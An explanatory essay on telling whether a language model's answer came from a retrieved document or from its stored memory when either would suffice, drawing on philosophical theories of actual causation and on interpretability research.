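# Document or memory? Tracing a language model's answer when either source alone would produce it

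## When the document and the model's memory give the same answer

A language model can find the answer to a factual question in the text that a user or a piece of software has put in its prompt, or in its weights. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Often both places hold the same answer, which makes it hard to tell which one the reply came from, and it is also hard to say what "came from" should mean. An answer's *provenance* is the source or sources it came from, under a stated account of "came from".

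### Memory and retrieval

A language model learns facts by predicting missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. After each round of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights so that the right words become slightly more probable. A model that has often had to complete sentences about Franklin Roosevelt's birth becomes more likely to complete them with 1882, and it can later give the year in reply to a question. A model's *parametric memory*, or memory for short, is what it can recall from its weights without a document ("parameter" is another word for weight). In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) measured this recall by training versions of Google's T5 model to answer questions with no accompanying text. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the version with 220 million weights scored 29.1%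 and the version with 11 billion scored 50.1%.

A model can fail to recall a fact that its weights hold, so "the model knows it" needs a definition. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model has *encoded* a fact if it can usually supply it when given the original Wikipedia text leading up to it. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers each of four questions about it correctly. Two of the questions reverse the relation, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33%.

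Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a source outside the model's weights. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about a hundred words. For each question, a search component picked the five or ten passages that matched it best. A language model then computed how probable each possible answer was given the question and a passage, and the system combined the results across passages. Many later systems instead paste the retrieved text into the prompt. That text is the *retrieved context*, or "the document" when there is only one.

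Older question-answering systems often copied their answers from retrieved documents, which left little doubt about the source. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) note in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that the field traditionally relied on these documents for provenance. When a system composes its own answer, the retrieved documents are weaker evidence of where the answer came from. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into a search engine, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Document and memory could also contribute to the same sentence. When the system wrote about Hemingway, a retrieved passage seemed to steer it to the start of a book title, which it could then finish from its weights alone.

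Roberts and colleagues compared their test to an exam, and researchers still use the comparison. In a *closed-book run*, the model answers the question with no document. In an *open-book run*, it answers the same question with the document in its prompt. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares the two for nanochat, a family of small models. Larger versions did better closed-book, and every version improved a great deal when given a passage containing the answer, but the relative improvement shrank as the models grew. Part of this decline is arithmetic, since a model that already gets more questions right has less room to improve. But larger models could also have produced a larger share of what the passages contain without reading them.

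### The capital of France

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of France?" and supplies a one-sentence document, "The capital of France is Paris." The model answers "Paris". *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, also pairs the question with unhelpful documents. When the document is "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." or "Snow melted slowly on the hills.", the model still answers "Paris", which must then have come from memory.

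Two things vary here: whether the document is present, and whether the model knows the fact. That gives four combinations.

| | The model knows the fact | The model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful document present** | "Paris"; either source would be enough (**the redundant case**) | "Paris", from the document |
| **No helpful document** | "Paris", from memory | A wrong guess, or no answer |

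The right-hand column requires the reader to imagine a model whose training text never gave the capital of France, or to replace the fact with an obscure one. "Paris" is the expected answer in three of the four cells, so seeing it rules out very little. In the two cells with a single source, the answer must have come from that source. The *redundant case* is a question for which the document alone and memory alone would each produce the same answer, so knowing the cell doesn't tell us where the answer came from.

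The document and the model's memory often give the same answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested 425 claims by Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, that contained a number, typically a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. Without the passages, the model could still produce the number for 220 of the claims, a little over half. A larger model with a better memory could presumably do so for more.

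### Only the document has an off switch

An experimenter can move from the top row of the table to the bottom row by deleting a sentence from the prompt, but can't move from the left column to the right this way. The probability of an answer is p(y | x, z; θ), where x is the question, z the document, y the answer and θ the weights. The closed-book run leaves out z, but no run can leave out θ, because the model uses the same weights that hold the fact about France to understand English and to pick a city out of a sentence about capitals. An instruction to use only the document doesn't remove the fact from the weights, since it changes only the prompt.

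Roberts and colleagues noted early on that the way such models learn gives no means of explicitly removing a piece of knowledge. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026). To get models with hardly any factual recall, they trained new ones from scratch on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. Closed-book accuracy fell to almost nothing, although the software had missed 10–13% of the names. This gave them a second model with a different training history, rather than the first model with its memory turned off.

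The asymmetry weakens the evidence that the document and memory are redundant. A closed-book run can show that memory alone yields "Paris", but if the model knows the fact, no run can show that the document alone would. The experimenter has to infer that from how the model handles documents about things it has never encountered. This inference is usually safe for a sentence as plain as the one about France, but less so for long or ambiguous documents.

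Researchers who need examples with a known source tend to avoid the redundant case. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure, AttriWiki, that first tests what a model knows and then generates examples in which only the document or only memory is available. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but they describe only the two single-source cases, so applying them to the redundant case is extrapolation.

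Deleting the document can also mislead. Many tools for *context attribution* (finding which parts of a prompt contributed to an answer) score a passage by how much the answer changes when the passage is removed. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a programmer's question about pandas, a widely used software library. The documentation in the prompt confirms that a certain command works in version 1, but the model may have learned that in training. If so, removing the passage hardly changes the answer, and the passage scores low, just as an irrelevant one would. A system that discards low-scoring passages could therefore remove the text that a user needs to check the answer.

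### Who needs to know

When a model correctly names the capital of France and the document supports it, someone who wants only a correct answer and a way to check it doesn't need to know whether the answer came from the document or the model's memory. Other people rely on more than the answer being correct and checkable.

An auditor may have to establish whether a system reads its documents at all. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) mentions search, customer support and medical question answering as areas where deployed systems depend on the assumption that it does. *The Library Theorem* (2026) reports experiments in which that assumption failed. A model had to look up answers by opening pages, and each opening was a separate action that could be counted. When the pages held familiar encyclopedia content, the model often answered from memory, and in one condition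 it opened no data pages in more than half of the trials. With unfamiliar content it followed the look-up procedure. An audit made up of well-known facts would therefore be a very poor test of such a system, since the answers could be right even if the model hadn't read the pages. The auditor could still check the log of page openings in that case. When the document is already in the prompt, the model processes all of it, and no log shows which parts affected the answer.

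The person who maintains the documents expects the answers to change when the documents do. Lewis and colleagues found some early support for this. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, giving it a copy of Wikipedia from one of those dates. When the copy matched the date they asked about, the system was right 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong copy, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 office-holders and 4% for those of 2018. So the answers largely followed the documents. But this was only one system, its developers had trained it to use retrieved text, and they had picked offices on which the two copies disagreed. A maintainer who tests a system before an update, while its documents and its memory still agree, will see correct answers whichever source they come from.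 The difference shows only after the document has changed, when an answer from memory is out of date.

According to Abbas and colleagues, a citation implies both that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give an example similar to the France one, in which a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have recalled the answer and then found a document to match. The reader sees the same words and the same citation either way. A reliable passage about Berlin confirms that Berlin is the capital however the model got there, so Abbas and colleagues seem to go too far when they hold that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. But the reader still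 cannot tell from the citation whether the model would have answered differently if the passage had been different, and for a drug dose or a clause in a contract, that may be what they most want to know.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Much of the confusion about provenance comes from treating three questions as one.

*Does the document support the answer?* A person can settle this by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the model. One common test is whether it sounds right to say "According to this document," followed by the statement being checked. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) take this test from earlier work and call a source that passes a test of this kind a *corroborative* attribution.

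Whether memory could have supplied the answer depends only on the model and the question. The obvious test is a closed-book run, where the model gets the question without the document. But Calderon and colleagues point out that a model may recall a fact under one wording of the question and not under another.

*Which source produced the answer?* This question is about a single run of the model with the document in place. Worledge and colleagues call identifying a source that influenced an output *contributive* attribution, as opposed to *corroborative* attribution. They were thinking mainly of training data, but Abbas and colleagues apply the same two terms to documents in the prompt. Worledge and colleagues note that people working in law can need both kinds. They can need corroborative attribution to check that a generated document complies with local law, and contributive attribution to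 find out which texts it borrowed its concepts from.

Answers to the first two questions sometimes settle the third. If the document is the sentence about Ottawa and the model says "Paris", the document does not support the answer and memory could have supplied it, so the answer came from memory. Afendulev and colleagues also gave the model a false document, "The capital of France is Tokyo.", and told it to follow relevant documents even when they contradicted its own knowledge. The model answered "Tokyo", which the document supports and memory would not have supplied, so the answer came from the document. In both cases, we can identify the source because the other one could not have produced the answer. With the sentence about Paris, we can't rule out either source. The document supports the answer and memory could have supplied it, whether the two sources produced it together (overdetermination,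 in the philosophers' term) or one produced it alone and the other would have produced it otherwise (preemption).

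## The but-for test and why it finds no cause

To decide whether the document produced "Paris", we can ask whether the model would have said "Paris" without it. This is the *but-for test*, which counts a factor as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an event e *causally depends* on an event c if and only if e would occur if c did, and would not occur if c did not. When both events have happened, the first condition is already met, so only the second needs checking.

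To check it, we keep everything the same until just before c, then remove c, without asking what would have led to its absence. For the question about France, we keep the same model, question and instructions but leave out the document, without considering why a user might not have attached it.

In the table's redundant case, the model still says "Paris" from memory when the document is removed. If the memory were removed instead, which is only a thought experiment, the model would still say "Paris" from the document. Without either source, it would not say "Paris". By the but-for test, then, neither source is a cause, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

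Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, remarks that it is hard to see how the but-for test could be wrong when it does identify a cause, but that it does not recognise enough causes. We can therefore trust it in the cells with a single source. If the model has never learned the capital of France, removing the document removes "Paris", so the document was a cause. In the redundant case, a negative result means that the model would have given the same answer without the document. That is useful to someone deciding whether to keep paying for the document, but it doesn't show whether the model used it.

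The result also depends on what replaces the document. In Dyrkolbotn's formal version, a variable is a but-for cause of an outcome if *some* other value would have prevented the outcome. Deleting the document or swapping it for the sentence about Ottawa doesn't prevent "Paris". But Afendulev and colleagues' false document, together with the instruction to follow it, made the model answer "Tokyo". If we allow that document as an alternative value, the true one becomes a but-for cause of "Paris". Lewis's original test compares the document with its absence, and the difference between removing a cause and altering it became important in his later work.

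### Two stones and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, hard enough to break it. In one version, both stones hit at the same instant. In another, Suzy's stone arrives first, and Billy's flies through the air where the bottle used to be. The but-for test gives the same result in both versions, because the bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown.

Most people treat the two cases differently. When Suzy's stone arrives first, they say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. This is *preemption*, in which one sufficient cause operates and prevents a second from operating. When the stones hit together, it is *overdetermination*, in which two sufficient causes both operate. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) thinks it unclear whether to call each throw a cause in that case or neither, though we can still say that the combination was one. We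 can't say that Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's was not.

A language model could work in either way. It passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to an internal record from which the model computes the next word. With overdetermination, some components would copy "Paris" from the document while others recalled it from the weights. Both signals would reach the final layer, each strong enough to produce the word, so the answer would come from both sources. With preemption, finding "Paris" in the document might stop the model from recalling it, or recalling it might stop the model from copying it. In either case the answer would come from one source, and the other would be a backup.

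All of these arrangements produce "Paris" in the same three cells and not in the fourth. An experimenter who recorded only whether the answer was "Paris" could not tell which arrangement the model had, even after rerunning it a thousand times in every cell.

### Lewis's first repair: chains

Lewis knew from the start that preemption was a problem for his definition. His solution was to count c as a cause of e if a chain of events leads from c to e, each depending on the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, doesn't shoot. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have fired if she hadn't. But it does depend on her bullet in mid-flight, since by then the second assassin has decided not to shoot.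 The bullet in turn depends on her taking aim, which completes a chain from her to the death, while no such chain runs from the second assassin.

Suppose a model recalls "Paris" in its early layers and this switches off copying from the document. If we deleted the recalled word at a middle layer, after copying had stopped, the model would lose the answer. The answer depends on the recalled word, and the recalled word depends on memory, so memory caused the answer. If copying switched off recall instead, the same reasoning would show that the document caused the answer. This is the result we wanted, but to get it an experimenter has to find the right signal inside the network and delete it after the backup has shut down, rather than just compare prompts and answers.

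Chains don't help with the bottle, because Billy's stone is in the air at the same time as Suzy's, and the bottle would still break if hers vanished halfway. Likewise, if copying and recall both ran until one blocked the other near the last layer, there might be no earlier point where deleting the winning signal would lose the answer. With overdetermination, there is no point where deleting just one of the signals would lose the answer.

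### Lewis's second repair: influence

By 2000 Lewis was asking when and how an effect would have occurred, as well as whether it would have. On this account, c influences e if a substantial range of slightly different versions of c would have led to versions of e, at least some of which differ from one another, and c causes e if a chain of influence runs from c to e. If Suzy had thrown a heavier stone, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently, while the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

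In the bottle example, timing helps considerably in identifying Suzy's throw as the cause, because without it the bottle would have broken a moment later. Timing is less helpful for a one-word answer, because a standard model computes it after the same number of layers whether or not the prompt contains a document. The form of the answer is more promising evidence. If the document had read "PARIS" and the reply had also come out in capitals, the document would have influenced how the model answered, even though memory could have supplied the name.

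The closest parallel to the redundant case is Lewis's story of a sergeant and a major who both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers would have advanced on either order alone, but they obey the senior officer when orders conflict, so Lewis says that they advance because of the major. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. A model that answers "Tokyo" when the document says Tokyo responds to the document as the soldiers respond to the major. To complete the comparison, we would also have to alter the memory and leave the document alone, to see whether a model that had learned that the capital was Lyon would still answer "Paris". If it would, influence distinguishes the two sources where the but-for test could not, and it favours the document as the cause.

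But that pattern doesn't prove that the model copied the word. An example Lewis borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt helps show why.

 

A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and will take control if he is about to do otherwise. She reads his brain, sees that he will do what she wants, and does nothing. Jones's own brain state caused his behavior, even though changing it would not have changed the outcome. Similarly, a model might recall an answer, compare it with the document and overwrite it only if they disagree. Asked for the capital of France, it recalls "Paris", which matches the document, so it outputs the word it recalled. The answer would change if the document said "Tokyo", but not if the model recalled "Lyon", because the model would then correct it to "Paris". This is the same pattern as in the case of the major and the sergeant, yet here the model recalled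 the word and copied nothing from the document.

Lewis restores Jones's brain state as a cause by appealing to a causal chain, and the same move would restore the model's memory. The document would also remain a cause, because altering it alters the answer. That may be acceptable, since the document served as a check on the answer, but checking an answer is different from supplying it. Swapping in a false document shows that the document can determine the model's answer, but not which source supplied the word when the two agreed.

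### Redundant parts inside a network

The same difficulty arises when researchers look inside a model. They often test a component by *ablating* it (replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input) and measuring how the model's answer changes. This applies the but-for test to one component at a time. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the test systematically misses redundant causes.

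In Mueller's example, two neurons, A1 and A2, both feed a third, B. Either one can drive B close to its maximum, so B rises only a little further when both are active. Ablating only one of them therefore makes little difference, and a researcher who tried each in turn might conclude that neither contributes. Mueller imagines A1 detecting geographical terms, A2 detecting political terms and B predicting country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors would look interchangeable, although they respond to different things.

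Mueller also discusses preemption, which researchers had already found in backup components that take over when others fail. He holds that simple ablation would find the main component and miss only its backup. This fits badly with his own stone-throwing example, in which the bottle breaks even if Suzy never throws. Ablation would reveal the main component only if the backup did not fully make up for its loss.

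Mueller's most direct remedy is to ablate components in combination. A hundred components have about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to try, so he suggests searching step by step. He also recommends using more varied data, testing methods on small models built with known redundancy, and activating components that are normally inactive as well as silencing active ones. Here the four cells already cover every combination of document and memory, and the obstacle is that there is no way to switch the memory off.

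*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of testing in both directions. It describes connections inside a network as three kinds of logic gate: in an AND gate every input is necessary, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each input adds to the effect. Spoiling inputs in a normal run reveals AND gates but can't recover a complete OR gate. Restoring inputs in a spoiled run reveals OR gates but can't recover a complete AND gate. Both tests reveal ADDER gates. Deleting the document is the first kind of test, and giving it to a model that doesn't know the fact is roughly the second. In the France example, deletion changes nothing and supplying the document is enough, which is how an OR gate behaves. But both versions of the bottle story also fit an OR gate, so knowing that either source is enough doesn't tell us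 whether both operated.

It is less certain how often this happens in real networks. Mueller concedes that when several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so each makes a measurable difference that ablation can detect. He also wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) provides more recent evidence of redundancy, from tests of models' ability to copy. In small models, or early in training, removing one or two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) destroyed this ability. In large models late in training, destroying it required removing three, and removing heads one at a time no longer gave a clear signal. This supports Mueller's warning about single ablations, but the three heads could have been either working together or acting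 as substitutes for one another.

### Would probabilities settle it?

Mueller's concession suggests a reply to the whole problem. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so we can look at more than whether it says "Paris". If the document raises the probability of "Paris" even slightly when the model could already answer from memory, we can measure the increase and credit the document with it.

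Here is an invented example. The log-odds in the last column are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.

| Sources available | Probability of "Paris" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.944 |
| Memory alone | 0.95 | 2.944 |
| Document alone | 0.97 | 3.476 |
| Both | 0.99 | 4.595 |

Together the sources raise the probability by 0.94. Given memory, the document adds only 0.04, and given the document, memory adds only 0.02. These are about 4% and 2% of the total. In log-odds, the document adds about 1.65 and memory about 1.12, out of a total of 7.54, or 22% and 15%. Both sources now register, but whether they register as causes depends on how large a share we require:

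| Smallest share that counts | Verdict by probability | Verdict by log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Document only | Both |
| 10% | Neither | Both |
| 20% | Neither | Document only |

Probability is useful for measuring how often a user would see "Paris", and for that purpose a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 is small. Log-odds are closer to the scores that the network adds up before converting them into probabilities, and they reflect the drop in the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to 1%. Even in log-odds, though, we can't split the total into one fixed contribution from each source, because the document adds 6.42 if we supply it first and 1.65 if we supply it second.

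Choosing a threshold is no easier. In Lewis's extension of the theory to chancy events, e depends on c if the chance of e would have been *much less* without c. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is hardly large enough, so neither source counts as a cause under this version either.

Without a threshold, too many things count as causes. Lewis points out that if poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the time and manner of the death, yet we don't ordinarily count it as a cause. Similarly, an extra comma in the prompt may shift the probability of "Paris" a little.

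Dyrkolbotn uses a poisoning case to show how hard it is to draw the line between causes and non-causes. Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison, and Jane gives him some as well. Many people would hesitate to call Jane a cause of his death if she gives 1% of a dose, but few would deny it if she gives 99%, and no percentage in between marks the change. He prefers to treat causes as contributions, however small. That avoids drawing a line, but then "the document contributed" no longer distinguishes a document that supplied the answer from one that barely affected it.

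The document adds more than memory on both scales only because the document alone works better than memory alone (0.97 against 0.95). Both subtractions start from the same figure, 0.99, so the source that works better alone ranks first on any scale that rises with probability. The ranking therefore gives no information about what happened when the model had both.

A more basic objection is that something can raise the chance of an outcome without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Billy's throw makes the bottle more likely to break, even when Suzy's stone gets there first. Two more invented models show how this applies to the figures above. Both write out reasoning before they answer, so one run can differ from another. The first always starts with the document, which gives "Paris" in 97 runs out of 100. In the other three it uses memory, which gives "Paris" twice.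 The second always starts with memory, which gives "Paris" in 95 runs out of 100. In the other five it uses the document, which gives "Paris" four times. Each model answers "Paris" in 99 runs out of 100, and each could have exactly the single-source probabilities in the table. Yet the document produced 97 of the first model's 99 correct answers and only four of the second's.

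## Definitions of actual cause that allow for a second sufficient source

Two language models can answer "Paris" equally often under every combination of document and memory and still get the word from different sources. To capture that difference, a definition of cause has to start from a description of what happens between the prompt and the answer. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions based on this kind of description since about 2000. They define *actual cause*, which is what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion rather than what tends to cause such outcomes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that thirty years of heavy smoking gave David cancer last year.

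### Structural equations

Most of these definitions use *structural equations*. A causal model here is a list of variables with an equation for each variable it explains. The values of the other variables, such as whether a user attached a document, are set outside the model. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe each equation as a distinct mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. The right-hand side of an equation determines the left, as in an assignment in a computer program, and never the reverse. For example, if fire = lightning OR match, removing both the lightning and the match prevents the fire, but putting out the fire with a hose doesn't undo the lightning.

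We *intervene* on a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and solving the remaining equations again. The but-for test is an intervention on one variable that leaves the others to follow their own equations.

Halpern and Pearl define causes with equations that already describe causal influence. They answer the concern that this may be circular by saying that they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. They use the equations to state general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and then apply their definition to work out what caused one particular fire.

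For the question about France, let *document* be 1 if the prompt contains the sentence about Paris and 0 if it doesn't. Let *memory* be 1 if the language model knows the fact, and *answer* be 1 if it replies "Paris". Model 1 has a single equation:

> answer = document OR memory

Model 2 has two more variables, for what happens inside the network:

> reading = document
>
> recall = memory AND NOT reading
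>
> answer = reading OR recall

In Model 1, either source is enough and neither interferes with the other, so the redundant case is one of overdetermination. In Model 2, the network reads whenever there is a document, and it recalls only if it knows the fact and has not already read it. That makes the redundant case one of preemption, with memory as the backup. (Exchanging the two sources gives a model in which recall prevents reading, and everything below applies to it in reverse.) These are the values in Model 2 for each combination of inputs:

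| document | memory | reading | recall | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model 1 gives exactly the same last column.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their original definition in 2001. It keeps the but-for test but allows us to apply it in altered circumstances. Let X be the suspected cause and x its actual value. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

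1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. We can divide the variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find another value x′ for X and some values w for W, such that (a) the outcome fails when we set X to x′ and W to w, and (b) the outcome holds when we set W to w but leave X at x, even if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. If X is a combination of variables, no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

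Part (a) is the but-for test under the circumstances w. Part (b) prevents us from changing the circumstances so much that we start a process that wasn't operating.

Halpern's 2015 modification changes only the second condition. The condition now requires a set W of other variables such that the outcome fails when we set X to x′ and hold W at the values it *actually had*. The original definition also allowed us to set W to other values. Part (b) is no longer needed, because holding variables at their actual values can't change the actual outcome.

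In Model 1, the document is a cause under the original definition. If we put memory in W and set it to 0, the answer is 0 without the document and 1 with it, so both parts of condition 2 hold. Memory is also a cause, by the same argument with the two sources swapped.

The modified definition doesn't allow us to set memory to 0, because the language model actually knows the fact. Whether we leave memory alone or freeze it at 1, the answer is still 1 when we remove the document. So the document by itself is not a cause, and neither is memory. But a cause can be a combination of variables. Setting both document and memory to 0 changes the answer, and setting only one of them to 0 doesn't, so the pair is a cause. Halpern calls each member of such a pair *part of a cause*. He considers this an advantage because it distinguishes cases where either factor is enough from cases where both are necessary.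 Suppose the document had said only that the capital of France is the city with the Eiffel Tower, and the model had needed its memory to supply the name. Each source would then pass the but-for test and be a cause by itself under every version of the definition.

In Model 2, removing the document turns recall on, and recall supplies the answer. But recall was off in the actual run, so the modified definition lets us freeze it at 0. Removing the document then makes both reading and the answer 0, so the document is a cause. Memory is not a cause by itself, because as long as the document is there, reading and the answer are both 1, whatever we do to memory and whatever we freeze. Memory isn't part of a larger cause either, because any combination that prevents the answer must include the document or reading, and each of those is enough without memory.

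The original definition gives the same result in Model 2 by a different argument. To test the document, we can set memory to 0 as before. To test memory, we set document to 0. Part (a) then holds, since a network with neither source doesn't answer "Paris". Part (b) requires the answer to stay the same when we return recall to its actual value of 0. It fails because the network then has neither the document nor recall to produce the answer. So memory is not a cause, and the argument relies on the same imaginary run that made the document a cause under the modified definition, in which the network knows the fact, has no document and still fails to recall it.

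*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the structure of Model 2. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. Changing only her gender wouldn't have got her the loan, since the bank would then have checked her score and refused her for that. Changing only her score wouldn't have helped either. But she never failed a credit check. If we hold that fixed and suppose she had been a man, she gets the loan, so her gender caused the refusal and her credit score didn't. SHAP, a widely used tool for scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction, tends to divide the responsibility about equally between the two, which is misleading because the bank never looked at her score.

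The original definition can wrongly count an unused document as a cause. Halpern illustrates the flaw with a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his. Under the original definition, A's loading B's gun is a cause of the death. Similarly, suppose that in a network, answer = (document AND attention) OR memory, where the fact is stored in memory and attention is 0. If we set attention to 1 and memory to 0, the answer depends on the document, and part (b) also holds. The document would therefore count as a cause of "Paris" even though the network didn't use it.

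Halpern and Pearl's 2005 update blocks this by requiring part (b) to hold even when we make only some of the changes in W. If we set memory to 0 and leave attention at 0, the model no longer gives the answer even though the document is there, so the document fails the test. The modified definition gets the same result more simply, because it only lets us hold attention at its actual value of 0, and the document then makes no difference.

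### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright addressed the same problem with the NESS test, which stands for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. A condition is a cause under this test if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. In Model 1, the document is a sufficient set by itself. Removing it leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient for the answer, so the document is a cause. Memory is also a cause by the same argument. The presence of another sufficient set doesn't change the result, as it does under the but-for test.

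Model 2 is harder, because the verdict depends on what "sufficient" means. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) points out that Wright's statement of the test doesn't define the word. The obvious definition, that a set is sufficient if the outcome follows whenever we bring the set about, lets through factors that didn't cause the outcome. Suppose that Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Sharon then shoots Victoria. Poisoning the tea guarantees Victoria's death, so it passes the test even though the shot killed her first. Memory passes in Model 2 for the same reason, since a network that has stored the fact will answer "Paris" with or without a document, even in a run where it didn't retrieve the fact from memory.

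Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, avoids this by following the equations one step at a time, as Wright's later writing suggests. A set is sufficient for a variable's value only if that variable's own equation yields the value regardless of the variables outside the set. A necessary element of such a set is a direct cause, and anything connected to the value by a chain of direct causes is also a cause. In Model 2, document = 1 is sufficient for reading = 1, which is sufficient for answer = 1, so a chain runs from the document to the answer. Memory appears only in the equation for recall, and recall was 0. Knowing the fact did not help keep recall at 0, nor did recall being 0 help produce the answer, so no chain runs from memory to the answer.

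This repair has the awkward result that the document's absence counts as a cause of "Paris" in the closed-book run. The absence sets reading to 0, which together with memory sets recall to 1, and recall sets the answer to 1. In the stone-throwing case, the parallel result is that Suzy's *not* throwing causes the bottle to break, which Beckers calls unacceptable. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens avoided such results with a rule that something is not a cause if its opposite would also have been one. But under that rule the document isn't a cause in the open-book run either, since its absence would have led to "Paris" through recall.

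Beckers's *counterfactual NESS* definition compares the routes instead. Something is a cause if a chain leads from it to the outcome and some alternative to it would not have led there by the same route or part of it. In the open-book run, the document leads to the answer through reading. Its absence would have led there through reading and then recall, which is a longer route, so the document is a cause. In the closed-book run, the document's absence leads to the answer through reading and then recall. The document would have led there through reading alone, which is part of that route, so its absence is not a cause.

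*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) systematically combines six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions. One is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition, which is therefore a form of the NESS idea. The modified definition takes the actual surroundings as given when testing for sufficiency. In Model 1 those surroundings include the fact stored in the network, so "Paris" still follows when we remove the document, and the document is not necessary.

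Beckers recommends a definition with a stricter sufficiency condition. The set must guarantee the outcome, and each step on the way to it, whatever values the variables outside that route take. In Model 1, the document meets this condition and its absence doesn't, so the document is a cause by itself, and so is memory. In Model 2, only the document is.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither source | Neither source |
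| Original Halpern–Pearl definition | Each source | Document |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | The pair, with each source part of a cause | Document |
| NESS, with the obvious meaning of "sufficient" | Each source | Each source |
| NESS, step by step | Each source | Document |
| Counterfactual NESS | Each source | Document |
| Beckers's definition of 2021 | Each source | Document |

The definitions give different results in other cases. Beckers discusses a case by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one shot would have been enough. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause, because if he had held back, so would everyone else. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable.

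A language model could have the same structure if it needed the document as a cue to recall "Paris", and both the copied word and the recalled word then reached the final layer. Removing the document would remove both. Under the modified definition, the recall would be neither a cause nor part of one, even though it occurred and was enough to produce the answer. It would be a cause under the original definition and under Beckers's. This could well happen, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have encoded.

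### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any other voter's choice became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1.

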